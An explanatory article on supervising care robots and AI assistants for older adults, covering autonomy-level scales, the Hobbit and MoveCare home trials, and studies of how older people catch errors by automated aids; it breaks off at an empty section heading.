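# Autonomy, dependence and oversight when AI agents care for older adults

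## What are care robots and AI assistants, and what does overseeing one involve?

Care robots and AI assistants for older adults are machines and programs that help with everyday needs such as taking medicine, keeping appointments, talking to relatives and getting help after a fall. Some have a body that can roll around or wag a tail, while others are a voice from a speaker. Those in ordinary homes talk, remind, watch and report, but rarely lift, wash or feed anyone. Roboticists use the term "socially assistive robot", which David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić defined in 2005, for a robot that helps through talk, prompts and guidance.

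Interest in care robots and AI assistants has grown along with the shortage of care workers. The oldest American baby boomers turn 80 in 2026, and ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a worsening shortage of home care aides in the United States, caused by low wages and high turnover.

Oversight of a care robot depends about as much on where it is used as on what kind of machine it is. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, contrast the two main settings. A care home has staff on site, scheduled rounds and usually somebody who can reset a device. A private home has relatives and visiting carers, often with long gaps between visits, and when something breaks the household phones a helpline, finds a neighbour or manages without it. The same reminder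 robot can therefore have several supervisors in a care home and none in a private home.

### The kinds of system

Companion robots are socially assistive robots and robot pets whose main purpose is company. Sony's robotic dog Aibo, for example, does no housework (Newsday, *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship*, 2026). A medical school in Kawasaki, Japan, uses one. Newer robot pets are designed to do more. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) describes the Familiar, a furry prototype from May 2026 whose personality develops as its owner spends time with it.

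The best-known talking companion robot for older people is ElliQ, a tabletop device. It is a proactive assistant, meaning that it starts conversations without waiting for anyone to speak to it. A mobile home robot can also come and find the person. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, rolls into a New Hampshire living room several times a day to prompt a man with dementia to exercise, eat lunch or drink water.

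Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are far more common than either. The older form of Alexa sets an alarm, plays a song or turns off a light when someone asks it to. Home monitoring systems don't need conversation. The usual American example is the personal emergency response system, a console with a help button. The owner can add a detector that responds to a fall even if nobody presses the button.

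Another kind of assistant is the large language model (LLM) agent, which can carry out an errand as well as talk about it. An LLM is the kind of AI model behind current chatbots, and an AI agent is software, with or without a robot body, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. In July, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that Amazon had added a wallet for instant voice checkout on bookings to Alexa+, the LLM version of Alexa. In October, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that Alexa+ can book a holiday by voice.

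These categories overlap, and a device can move from one to another without looking any different. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reports that Amazon now gives Alexa+ to all Prime members at no extra charge, and that they can use it through their Echo speakers and displays. So a speaker that a son set up for his mother as a kitchen timer may now be able to spend her money. Whoever oversees it would then need to watch for purchases too, but couldn't tell that by looking at the speaker.

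### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes confusion because engineers and care workers use it for different things. Personal autonomy is an older person's ability to run their own life by their own values, which includes choosing to have help. Machine autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person's approval. Everyday cases show that giving a machine more autonomy doesn't necessarily leave the person with less.

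Suppose a 79-year-old man lives alone and manages everything except his medication. His daughter calls at eight every morning to ask whether he has taken it, and he stays home to answer. Then he buys a dispenser that opens the right compartment at the right time and beeps until he empties it. Machine autonomy has increased because the dispenser acts without asking anyone. His personal autonomy has increased too, because he has handed over a chore he didn't care about and still makes the decisions he does care about. He can now leave the house by half past seven, and he and his daughter can talk about other things when she calls.

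If his daughter instead chooses the hours and keeps the key, he has less say over his day, even though the dispenser works exactly as it did before. On the day of a long bus trip, for example, he would like to take his water tablet in the evening so that he doesn't need a toilet on the way, but he can't.

The same distinction appears in public funding rules. Washington State DSHS's *Long-Term Care Manual* (2025), written for case managers in the state's Department of Social and Health Services, sets out which devices Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, will buy for people receiving care. A device qualifies if it makes the client more independent in a daily task or if it substitutes for a human helper. A long-handled shoehorn qualifies because it lets the client put on their own shoes, and a machine that cleans a breathing mask qualifies because the carer no longer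 has to do it. A device can therefore qualify by saving the carer work without making the client more independent. The client must still agree to the device, and Medicaid pays for a medication reminder or dispenser only if the client can take the tablets unaided once reminded or once the tablets are dispensed.

### What overseeing a system takes

To oversee a system, a person must be able to notice that it has done something, understand what it did and why, judge whether that was right, and stop or correct it if it was not. Each of these four steps draws on different abilities, and a failure at any one is enough to leave a mistake uncorrected.

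Suppose a speaker announces at nine in the evening that it is time for a woman's blood pressure tablet, but she took it at breakfast. To notice the announcement, she has to be in the room and awake, with her hearing aid in and the television low. To understand it, she needs enough technical knowledge to realise that the speaker is following a schedule someone typed in and has no information about what she has taken. To judge it, she has to remember breakfast, or think to check the pill box and be able to see into it. She can easily intervene tonight by ignoring the reminder, but stopping it tomorrow is harder because she needs to know that the schedule is set in an app, who has the password, and how to change an entry on a small screen. If the device is a robot on wheels, she may also need to reach it, which is hard for someone who uses a walking frame.

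Judging is the difficult step, because it often requires the same ability that the assistant is there to support. People get medication reminders because they lose track of their medication, so those who need the reminders most may have no independent way to check them.

Missed actions are also harder to notice than wrong ones. If a reminder never comes because the internet connection dropped, there is no sound to alert the user, as there would be if it came at the wrong hour. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that core functions keep running when the network is down and that the system clearly flag which services are delayed or unavailable. They also recommend short prompts, large type, visible signs of what the device is sensing, and simple controls to pause or reset it. This is sensible design advice from a mainly technical chapter, but most of it addresses noticing problems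 and intervening, and features such as large type do not help users remember what happened.

Age alone does not determine whether someone can meet these demands. An 88-year-old retired electrician with bad knees may manage everything except getting to the robot. A 70-year-old woman with early memory loss may hear every word the robot says but have no idea whether to believe it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list hearing and sight problems, cognitive decline and unfamiliarity with digital devices as barriers, and people have these in different combinations.

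Several people can share these steps. In a care home, residents may talk to the robot while staff read the alerts. In private homes, families often install and troubleshoot the system. Sharing the work can cover steps the older person can't do, but it can also leave errors uncorrected. For example, a mother may hear a wrong reminder that she can't change, and her daughter, who could change it from her phone, doesn't hear it.

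### How far a system acts, and how well tried it is

"AI agent" has become a selling point, so researchers need a way to state what a given system does. The review *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), released in November 2026 ahead of journal publication, offers two scales for this. One of them, the A scale, records the highest level of action a system has demonstrated.

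| Level | What the system does | The missed pill |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data, without supporting a decision | A sensor in the lid records that nobody opened Tuesday's compartment. The record waits until someone looks at it. |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; people keep authority over care | The speaker says that Tuesday's tablet is still in the box, or the system texts the daughter. |
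| A2 | Proposes, prepares, coordinates or triggers an action that needs a person's authorisation or supervision | The assistant drafts a question to the pharmacist about taking the tablet late, and sends it only after a yes. |
| A3 | Carries out a care-relevant action without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | The dispenser locks the compartment once the safe hours have passed, so that nobody takes two doses close together. |

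The level depends little on how sophisticated the software is, and even a simple timer can rank at the top. Among the systems in the review, DOMUS operates devices in the home under defined rules and reaches A3. Another uses a local LLM with voice, emotion recognition, reminders and alerts to caregivers, but such a system can still rank low because it has no authority over care.

The scale does not specify which human is in charge, though, which matters for questions about older people. At A1 "humans" keep authority, and at A2 a human authorises the action. The text to the daughter counts as A1 because the system only alerts. It may seem more serious to the father, since the device has sent his family information he might have preferred to keep to himself. A system can stay at A1 for years while decisions gradually pass from the older person to relatives or staff.

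The M scale measures how close a system is to ordinary use. M0 is a design on paper. M1 is a prototype, a simulation or a laboratory test. M2 covers pilots, evaluations with real users and deployments in natural care settings. M3 is sustained deployment in the real world or routine use by a service. The two scales are separate because a robot can perform impressively in a laboratory and still be far from ready for a home with rugs and pets.

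### What the review found

Ragusa and colleagues searched three databases for English-language papers published from 2018 to April 2026. They screened 448 distinct records and kept 93 papers that each described a system in enough detail to classify. Two of the three authors are affiliated with the company CoAImed and declare that this did not influence the work.

Of the 93 systems, 67 (72%) were at A1, 4 at A0, 14 at A2 and 8 at A3. The 22 systems at A2 or A3 (23.7%) could prepare or take action in some form. On the other scale, 52 were prototypes or laboratory tests, 30 had reached pilots or real users, and only 4 were in sustained use, all at A1. One of these monitors symptoms in cancer patients, one monitors heart failure, one monitors lung function after a transplant, and one monitors residents of assisted-living communities who wear sensors. Only the last is specifically a service for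 older people, and its paper's title calls it a pilot intervention study, so the count of four may be too high.

The numbers are too small to conclude that systems which act fail to reach practice because they act. If four systems were drawn at random from these 93, about one time in three none of them would be at A2 or A3. Ragusa and colleagues also call the pattern descriptive, and suggest only as a plausible reading that A1 systems mature more easily because a person remains the last link in the chain.

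The papers also show no steady rise in machine autonomy. The share of systems that could act (those at A2 or A3) was 25.9% in 2018–2020, 13.6% in 2021–2023 and 27.3% from 2024 on. Machine learning became more common between the first two periods even though this share fell, and better prediction was mostly used to improve alerts.

Nine of the 16 systems with a robot body reached A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 without one (odds ratio 6.33, p = 0.002). This was the clearest statistical association in the review. One of the nine is a telepresence robot, a video screen on wheels, which its developers tried in a real home. A person picks the destination and the robot drives itself there, but the person can take back control. Mistakes can do more harm when a system has a body, because a robot that misreads a person getting out of bed may be standing in the way, whereas a wrong alert misinforms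 somebody.

Some of that association probably comes from how the review chose its robots. It included a robot only if the paper described it as part of a larger system linking sensors with monitoring, decisions, action or oversight, so a robot that just chats had little chance of being counted. None of the 16 robots was in sustained use, but only four systems in the review were, and four systems picked at random would include no robots nearly half the time.

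Ragusa and colleagues found that 24 of the 93 papers either described no identifiable mechanism for governing the system (human supervision, an override, an audit trail) or gave too little information to tell. This was true of 20 of the 67 papers at A1 and one of the 14 at A2. A prototype may have had an off switch that its paper did not mention. Still, developers often wrote least about who can stop the simplest systems, which are also the only ones in sustained use, perhaps because an alert seems too harmless to need a supervisor.

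All of this describes published systems for remote monitoring and assisted living. It leaves out consumer products, which are most of what an older person is likely to own. Ragusa and colleagues discuss ElliQ separately as a boundary case because it has reached commercial and public-sector use as a consumer device, while people outside the system make the clinical decisions. "None in sustained use" therefore applies only to robots built into care systems, not to the many companion robots in people's homes.

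### What is on sale and who pays, late 2026

Most of the commercial activity is in voice assistants. On 28 October Amazon (2026) announced five new Alexa devices, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display. The same day it launched Alexa+ in Japan, bundled with a shopping subscription. According to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), an Amazon executive at that event named older people among those who stand to benefit, through familiar care tasks such as checking whether they have taken their medicine and helping them book medical appointments.

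Humanoid robots get more attention than their usefulness so far justifies. Hitzemann (2026) reports in *Roboter gegen Einsamkeit* that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech is bringing out a humanoid meant to recognise feelings and keep people, especially older people, company over the long term. ABC News, however, reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and that one that trips could injure a person who cannot get out of its way.

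Public money has mostly gone to simpler equipment. Washington's Medicaid manual covers fall detection, GPS location and medication systems as additions to an emergency button, within a limit of $550 a year for assistive technology and related training. Until recently, it excluded nearly everything else that carried a monthly fee. Washington State DSHS's *WSR 25-21-065* (2025) removed that restriction in October 2025 to widen the range of devices people could get. Five months later, Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, announced in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device* (2026) that eligible Medicaid recipients across Washington could choose the robot as part of their care plan, with an app that lets caregivers set goals and receive updates. Sweatman's *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (2026) mentions several American states that subsidise companion robots through public health programmes.

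Hospitals and universities are still testing these machines. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are trying conversational robots and an AI voice with people who have Alzheimer's disease. In late October, UTMB (2026), a medical school and hospital system in Texas, was recruiting older adults for a study of whether ElliQ can help them manage their health at home. Washington had agreed to pay for it seven months earlier.

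## Who supervised the robots that were left in older people's homes?

Unlike a smart speaker, a mobile robot can fail by stopping in a doorway or setting off down the hall at midnight. Somebody then has to work out what happened and get the robot moving again, or make it stop. Two European projects, Hobbit and MoveCare, left wheeled robots in older people's homes for weeks at a time and recorded who did this work. Both had ended by 2020, before today's LLM assistants, so their evidence is about robots that follow programmed routines.

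### Hobbit

Hobbit is a wheeled robot 125 cm tall, with one arm, a touchscreen and a head with two small screens that display eyes. Its designers wanted it to prevent falls and to find people who had fallen. It could pick things up off the floor, patrol the rooms, deliver reminders, call for help, and offer games and exercises. In *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults*, Vincze, Bajones and colleagues (2016) put the cost of its parts at 16,000 euros. They chose its functions partly from a survey of 113 people. In the trials they set no schedule, so users could try whatever they liked.

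*Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bajones's doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account. Between April and August 2015, 18 households in Austria, Greece and Sweden each hosted one of five robots for about three weeks. The users, 16 of them women, were aged 75 to 90 and lived alone. All had at least a moderate problem with mobility, sight or hearing, and had either fallen in the past two years or worried about falling. The project excluded people too cognitively impaired to understand the robot, and homes with stairs, free-roaming pets or carpets that could not be removed.

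The trials totalled 371 days, but the robots were not working by themselves for all of that time. The thesis's table of working days lists 31 days for introductions, 75 with the robots off and 268 with them in use. These add up to 374, so at least one of the figures is slightly wrong. Even on the days in use, much of the robot did not work.

| Hobbit function | Days it worked fully | Days it worked partly | Days it did not work |
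|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 208 | 39 | 21 |
| Come when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Go to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency call | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Follow the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

The percentages in the thesis look better than this because a partly working day counts as half a working day. For example, picking up objects scores 23% for the first part of the trials, although it worked fully on only 9 of those 140 days.

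The first row matters most for supervision. The stop command was out of order or only partly working on 60 of the 268 days (22%). Users could also halt the robot by sending it to its charging station or telling it to take a break, and they often did both. These commands did not always work either. One participant complained that in the first week the robot drove around after being sent on a break. Users also asked for a way to shut the robot down completely and restart it themselves.

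Project staff did most of the remaining supervision. Each household had one contact person it could phone at any hour of any day. The contact had a list of which engineers dealt with which faults, and if a phone call didn't solve the problem, an engineer came to the house. Staff also tested the robot's functions at the start, middle and end of each stay. Many users said this support had given them the confidence to try the robot at all.

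Staff also controlled how the robot behaved. About halfway through each stay, they made it friendlier by having it use the person's name and offer to return favours. They did not tell users about the change, because they did not want expectations to affect the reaction. Users soon found the offers annoying, and the team cut them back during the trials.

Users tended to cancel robot actions that puzzled them. For almost every command, the log recorded a cancellation about half the time. This figure overstates users' impatience, because the log also recorded a cancellation when someone gave a new command before the last one had finished, or when the robot interrupted itself (it sometimes drove off to recharge in the middle of a game). Still, Bajones found that people who did not know why the robot had left its charging station would cancel the trip, and so lost some of the benefit of having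 the robot. Users also reported missing reminders and patrols as faults, but most of these reports involved one setting blocking another in a way nobody had made clear to them. Speech recognition failed most of the time for most people, who then switched to the touchscreen.

False alarms were another burden. The robots triggered 555 emergency alarms and the users 94, about two for every day of use, but nobody had an emergency. Bajones attributes the robots' share to mistakes by the fall detector and to the exercise programme, during which the software often mistook arm movements for a distress signal. A relative who received every alarm would probably have stopped answering within a week.

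Sixteen of the 18 users said that calling the robot worked well, and only one said the same about picking up objects. All but one thought Hobbit was safe to have at home, but it made none of them feel safer. Most saw it more as a toy than as a way to live at home for longer. Bajones also concludes that everyone used the robot daily. This is hard to reconcile with the log from one Swedish household, which has 15 inputs for the whole stay, although some log data may be missing.

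Publications about Hobbit give different numbers of households. There were 18 in total, seven each in Austria and Sweden and four in Greece, so the publications that report seven cover a single country. Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues analyse 16 in *Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults*. The questionnaire results in the thesis also cover 16, although the national figures printed with them still add up to 18. The two missing people were probably unused to computers, because the full group included nine people who used a computer every day and eight who rarely or never did, while the group of 16 included the same nine daily users but only six of the others. The missing two may well have been among those who needed the most help with the robot.

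### MoveCare and its monitoring system

MoveCare began its home trials in September 2019 and included remote supervision in its design. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) describes its wheeled robot, Giraff-X. Each apartment also had motion sensors, a door sensor and microphones. A program on remote servers decided when the robot should visit the person, on average two to five times a day. The robot might deliver a reminder, ask a question to check the person's memory, or ask them to step on a scale. It first had to find the person, then said why it had come and asked whether this was a good time. If the person said no, the visit was postponed.

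The team recruited 14 people over 65 in Milan and in Badajoz, Spain. All lived alone and had no cognitive impairment, and their homes had no pets, rugs or stairs. The participants had better ways to stop the robot than Hobbit's users did. A wireless button disabled the whole system, and an emergency button on the robot cut the power to its motors. The user could then push it by hand. Participants could also ask a technician to turn the robot off remotely, for instance before a trip. The robot never entered the bathroom, and users could also keep it out of other rooms.

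The robots were supervised through a website that the team called the Monitoring and Logging System. For each home, it showed the robot's position on a floor plan, its battery level, its current task, the state of every sensor and the room the person was probably in. It recorded events as they happened and saved a snapshot of every home each half hour, so a technician could replay any past period at up to 20 times normal speed.

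Early in the trials, for example, a microphone in a Milan apartment registered a call for help around midnight, though nobody had called. The robot spent about half an hour looking for the resident, who was in his bedroom with the door closed. It got stuck behind a half-closed door in another room and called out for assistance, which woke him. He found the robot, cancelled the visit and went back to bed. Two hours later the robot's battery was nearly flat and it woke him again, so he took it back to its charging station.

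In the morning he contacted the technical team. A technician replayed the night on the website and traced the trouble to the microphone. The team explained what had happened and over the next few days changed the system to prevent a repeat. He accepted the explanation and stayed in the trial.

The man and the technicians split the four steps of oversight. He noticed the fault and stopped it, and hours later they worked out what had gone wrong and made a lasting correction. The website could show events live, but in this account nobody was watching at midnight, so a man in his seventies had to get up twice to deal with the robot himself.

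He next reported that the robot was standing motionless in the middle of a room. He had not felt safe with it since that night, so he was watching it, and he was standing in its path. The technician asked him to step aside, and the robot drove home. Several other users had also blocked the robot's path without realizing it, and they moved once someone explained the problem.

In other cases the robot worked as designed, but the design was at fault. Clinicians on the project wanted it to ask open-ended memory questions, such as what the person in the next seat had been wearing on the user's last bus ride. Users contacted the team to say that the robot "had gone insane", and the team dropped the questions. The team learned of the problem because users had someone to complain to. It would not have appeared as an error in any log, because every component was working.

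The explanations also reassured people, in one case seemingly too much. A woman in Milan came home after a few days away and found the robot switched off in the middle of a room. The log showed that it had lost contact with its charging station, tried to dock again in the dark, failed and shut itself down. Luperto and colleagues write that this explanation convinced her that the robot did not move in her absence. By their own account it had moved, though for a harmless reason, and people who depend on a technician to read the log also depend on the technician to summarize it accurately.

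### How often the robots failed, and what users thought

The trial's results cover ten apartments and a total of 132 weeks, during which the system requested 1,539 visits of the three most common kinds. Of these, 1,130 succeeded, 177 failed and 232 did not take place. Luperto and colleagues report a success rate of 86%, which excludes the visits that did not take place; the rate is 73% of all visits requested. The researchers regard a cancelled visit as a good outcome because the system had recognised that conditions were wrong. That is reasonable if the person has gone shopping, but less reasonable for the roughly 7% of visits that did not take place because the system was offline, since internet failures caused some of those.

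The robots lost track of their own position 455 times, about once for every 30 metres they travelled, or three or four times a week in each home. According to Luperto and colleagues, the robots' routines for finding their place again were usually not enough, and they then had to ask the user for help. So the older people the robots were there to assist were probably the ones who most often got them going again. None of the robots hit anyone or damaged any furniture, which the team credits to slow, cautious driving, but that caution also made them get stuck more often.

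Some faults could not be fixed by the user or through the website. Three robots broke down so badly that the team replaced them, which took about two weeks each time. The 132 weeks do not include those gaps.

About a week after the robots were removed, a team member who had not dealt with the users asked them to rate the experience from 1 to 5. The median score for feeling safe while the robot moved was 5, though one person gave a 2 and two gave a 3. The median for whether the robot's movement helped with everyday tasks was 2. On that question, the Italians' median was 1 and the Spaniards' was 4, and the team suspects the translations were ambiguous. As with Hobbit, people felt comfortable around the robot but did not find it especially useful.

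Luperto and colleagues' main analysis of MoveCare covers ten users, but their table comparing it with earlier projects lists 13. They don't explain the number, which is probably the 14 recruits minus one who dropped out. The main analysis leaves out three more. One had such a poor internet connection that the robot could hardly move for almost the whole trial. Another, a 92-year-old in an assisted-living facility, kept the system off throughout. The third lived in the same facility, whose managers had the robot turned off when the Covid-19 lockdown began.

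These exclusions matter because Luperto and colleagues list as a main finding that remote supervision increased acceptance of the robots. Every household had the monitoring system, so there was no comparison group, and users rated the robot only once, so the ratings can't show a change over time. In the closest thing to a comparison, seven residents of a Spanish care facility tried the robot briefly before the main trial and also rated it highly for safety and ease of use, so high ratings evidently don't require months of remote support. The person who dropped out did so because the system wasn't working, again because of a bad internet connection, the one fault that also cuts off remote supervision. The ten apartments are therefore the ones where supervision had a fair chance of working.

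The individual cases are better evidence. The man with the midnight robot had good reason to quit, but after several explanations he stayed and gave it the highest safety rating. He would quite plausibly have left if nobody had answered the phone. But this is a judgement about a few people, and we can't tell from the trial how large the effect was.

### What remote supervision costs

Luperto and colleagues accept that remote supervision makes a robot more expensive to run. They do not say how many calls came in or how many hours staff spent on them, so any estimate is guesswork. Suppose each household needs half an hour of a technician's time a month. A thousand households would then need 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. Covering nights as well would add to the expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on the phone around the clock takes four or five employees,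 whether they serve 18 households or 18,000. That expense is heavy for a small trial but minor for a large company, provided that most problems can be solved by phone, because an engineer's visit costs about the same however many customers there are.

People who did not help design a robot can supervise it. Researchers who had helped design the system ran the Italian half of MoveCare, but outside contractors ran the Spanish half after only a couple of briefing sessions. The contractors relied heavily on the website, at first to learn what the robot could do, and at the end they called it essential. Visits that went ahead succeeded 84% of the time in Spain and 90% in Italy. The apartments and internet connections also differed, so this gap is weak evidence of how well the contractors did.

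Supervision also reduces privacy. To explain why a robot moved, a technician needs a record of where the robot was and usually of where the person was, including when they went out. A more detailed record makes faults easier to trace but reveals more about the person's day. The MoveCare team did at least tell users at installation which parts of the system it could see.

### A couple in New Hampshire, and robots in care homes

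In a more recent case, a Stretch 4 robot prompts a man with dementia in Durham, New Hampshire. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot with money from the National Institute on Aging, a US government research agency. ABC News reports that the project began when a woman who could not find enough home care workers wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the university, to ask about robotic dogs. The woman uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after her husband, who has had a brain injury since a car crash in 2012.

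At 59, both of them would have been too young for either European trial, and his dementia would have ruled him out of MoveCare and perhaps of Hobbit. The case therefore provides little evidence about old age itself, but it does involve a mobile robot living with someone who may be unable to judge what it tells him, which the larger trials avoided. It also differs from them because he does not live alone. His wife can see what the robot does, and the laboratory handles the technical side. There appear to be no published results from the project yet, so how often either has had to step in is unknown.

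Another recent study, *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026), combines two projects, and its title makes it easy to mistake for a home trial. In the first project, researchers placed 20 telepresence robots in five Canadian care homes between 2021 and 2024. Relatives started the calls and drove the robots remotely without help from staff, and the residents, who had dementia, did not have to do anything to take part. This was a real deployment, but someone controlled the robot whenever it moved, and care staff were in the building.

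The second project involved the Labrador Retriever, a robot that carries things such as food and medicine around a home. Nobody lived with the robot. Researchers demonstrated it to 33 older people, carers and service providers in Michigan, then questioned them for five to ten minutes. Hung and colleagues state that the answers reflect expectations rather than experience of using the robot. Neither project left a robot alone with an older person in a private home, so the study cannot show what supervision such a person would need.

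### Would better robots need less supervision?

Project staff did much of the supervising in the home trials. Luperto and colleagues list eight projects, including their own, that put mobile robots in older people's apartments, and they count six with remote supervision. Hobbit was one of the two without it, but its users had a 24-hour phone line and engineers who visited their homes.

These robots may have needed so much attention because they were prototypes, and some of the evidence suggests that a finished product would need far less. Hobbit's arm hardly ever worked, and no company could sell it in that state. Speech recognition did not work for most of Hobbit's users in 2015, but four years later the MoveCare robots got an answer in 98% of conversations once they had found the person. MoveCare's users asked for help mostly in the early days, and the team permanently fixed many of the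 causes, for example by stopping the robots from making routine visits at night.

But the MoveCare team had already tested its robot carefully before the trial. In the laboratory, its navigation, docking and speech recognition each succeeded well over 90% of the time. The team then ran it for nine days in a furnished apartment in Milan, where only three of its 116 visits failed. In the main trial, about one in seven attempted visits failed. Earlier tests had included each ingredient of the midnight incident (a false call for help, a person the robot couldn't reach, the late hour), and the robot had coped with each, but it had never faced all three at once. Such combinations are rare on any given day but become likely over months and across many homes, so more testing will catch some and miss others.

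The robots also spent 98% of their time parked. Luperto and colleagues found that most of the serious problems users reported began while the robots were parked, with a power cut, a lost connection or a robot that had slipped off its charger. Making a robot better at its tasks does little to prevent these problems, or to help when the robot is working properly but its owner can't tell. A robot that said "you are standing in my way" would have prevented several phone calls in Milan. But a robot that announced every such difficulty would be tiresome to live with, and Luperto and colleagues say they know of no clear solution.

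The reply is therefore probably right about repairs but weaker about the need for someone to call. The trials can't show how much weaker, because none of them tested what would happen without staff. The Durham robot can't show this either. A laboratory still runs it more than ten years after Hobbit, but as a research project it will always have researchers around.

A more practical problem is what happens to the support when a project ends. One MoveCare user in Milan, who enjoyed watching the robot wander around the house during the lockdown, asked to keep both the robot and its remote maintenance after the trial. The team provided both for another two months.

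## Can older people catch and correct an assistant's mistakes?

In the Hobbit and MoveCare trials, an older person who thought the robot had gone wrong could phone somebody who knew how it worked. Most people with a smart speaker or a reminder app have nobody like that, so they have to catch its mistakes themselves. For more than twenty years, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with simulated alarms and decision aids in laboratories. In some of these experiments, older people checked the machine more often than younger people did, contrary to the common worry that they simply believe what a machine tells them. They still missed some of its errors, probably in part because they had nothing reliable to check it against.

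### Two kinds of error

A warning system can fail by warning about something that isn't there (a false alarm) or by not warning about something that is (a miss). A medicine reminder gives a false alarm if it prompts someone to take a tablet they have already swallowed, and it misses if it gives no prompt when a tablet is due.

People can also rely on a warning system by acting on its alarms without checking or by relaxing while it is quiet, and the same person may do one but not the other. Suppose a woman looks in her pillbox whenever the speaker prompts her, but never at other times because she assumes that silence means nothing is due. She will catch nearly every false alarm but hardly any missed reminders. To catch those too, she would have to remember the schedule herself, which she bought the speaker to avoid.

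People who hear too many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones. However, Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, points out that experiments on alarms seldom gave people a way to find out whether an alarm was true. When people could check, they rarely ignored alarms. If they distrusted the alarms, they spent more time and effort checking them. So a woman who can check her pillbox may tolerate many false reminders before she starts ignoring them.

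### What the laboratory studies found about age

*A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, by Ho, Kiff and colleagues at Honeywell, summarises the experiment closest to home care, a simulation of taking medicines. Honeywell was developing a home monitoring system for older people at the time. In the simulation, a computer told younger and older participants which medicines to take, when and how much. Sometimes it skipped a medicine or gave the wrong dose.

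The older participants trusted the computer more than the younger ones did, and were more likely both to miss a medicine it had skipped and to take a wrong dose it had recommended. This over-reliance (accepting a system's output when it is wrong) was most common when the computer was highly reliable, but it was also frequent when the computer was right only 67.5% of the time. Ho and colleagues do not report how large the age differences were.

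The older participants tended to monitor the computer more than the younger ones did, so inattention does not explain these mistakes. Honeywell saw similar attentiveness when it installed its system in eleven homes between March and July 2003. People looked at it several times a day at first, and most were still checking its reports daily after several months, though nobody had asked them to.

Ho and colleagues think that older people are worse than younger people at catching a machine's failures only when the participants are busy. They cite two earlier studies in which participants handled one or two tasks at a time, and neither found this age difference. A flight simulation with three tasks did. The same could plausibly happen at home, where a reminder may come while someone is cooking and looking for their glasses. However, older and younger participants in the simulation rated their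 workload about the same, so asking someone whether they feel overloaded may not show whether they are about to miss something.

Sanchez's own experiment is more informative about the two kinds of reliance. Participants drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a warning system that lit up when a deer was in the way. They could press a key to steer around the deer. Their other task was to keep a drifting square inside a box. To see the view ahead, they had to hold down the space bar, and they couldn't work on the other task while they held it. Sanchez could count how often participants interrupted that task to look outside.

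The hour consisted of 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the warning system was wrong in 11. Ten of the errors were false alarms for one group and misses for another, and each group also had one error of the opposite kind near the end. Acting on a false alarm or failing to spot a deer counted as a collision, and the participant lost one acre each time.

Based on Sanchez's figures, the sensible strategy differed for each group. In the false-alarm group, 10 of the 60 alarms were false, but the system missed a problem in only one of 180 quiet periods, so their best strategy was to check the alarms and ignore the quiet periods. In the group with misses, only one of the 51 alarms was false, but the system missed a problem in 10 of 189 quiet periods, so their best strategy was to act on every alarm at once and glance outside during quiet periods.

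Younger participants mostly worked this out. After about half an hour, those in the group with misses began acting on alarms without checking them. Most older participants kept checking alarms for the whole hour, whichever kind of error they had encountered. During quiet periods, however, they adapted much as the younger participants did, and looked outside less if the system's errors were mainly false alarms. Older participants also learned to treat alarms differently in a version of the experiment where the system made no errors for the first half hour.

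Sanchez concludes that older people adjust to a machine's errors as younger people do, but take longer. The results for quiet periods support this. For alarms, "longer" is partly a guess, because in two of the three versions of the experiment the older participants had still not adjusted when the hour ended. In that hour they heard at least 50 alarms, and after each one a message on the screen showed whether they had got it right. Someone who gets one reminder a day would need about two months to hear that many, and wouldn't get that feedback.

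The older participants also rated the system higher for trust and reliability than the younger ones did, even though they checked its alarms more. A daughter who asks her father whether he trusts his reminder device may therefore learn little about whether he checks it. His answer may also depend on how the device has behaved lately, because recent errors lowered the ratings in Sanchez's experiment more than early ones did.

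Younger people were also cautious about alarms. Sanchez ran the same task with 20 farmers in their twenties or just under, who had all driven tractors and combines. Among those whose system's errors were mainly misses, 70% or more kept checking the alarms throughout. Sanchez suggests they may have taken one error as a sign that the system was damaged, because farm machinery seldom makes errors unless it has broken. People bring habits from other machines, so a retired electrician and a retired teacher may react differently to the same faulty speaker.

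People who are too cautious may also ignore good advice. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) had 45 younger and 45 older adults screen simulated X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone and some had a computer aid, which flagged 90% of the bags it should have flagged and 25% of those it shouldn't have. The aid helped younger participants distinguish bags that should be flagged from those that shouldn't, but it didn't help older participants, although both age groups thought it about equally reliable. McCarley and colleagues took this to suggest that the older participants made too little use of the aid's recommendations.

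This looks like the opposite of the medicine simulation, where older people followed the computer too much. One possible reason is that a luggage screener can judge the evidence on the screen, while somebody following a medicine schedule has to remember the right dose. People may defer to the machine more readily when they can't see the evidence themselves. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

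### Is memory the reason?

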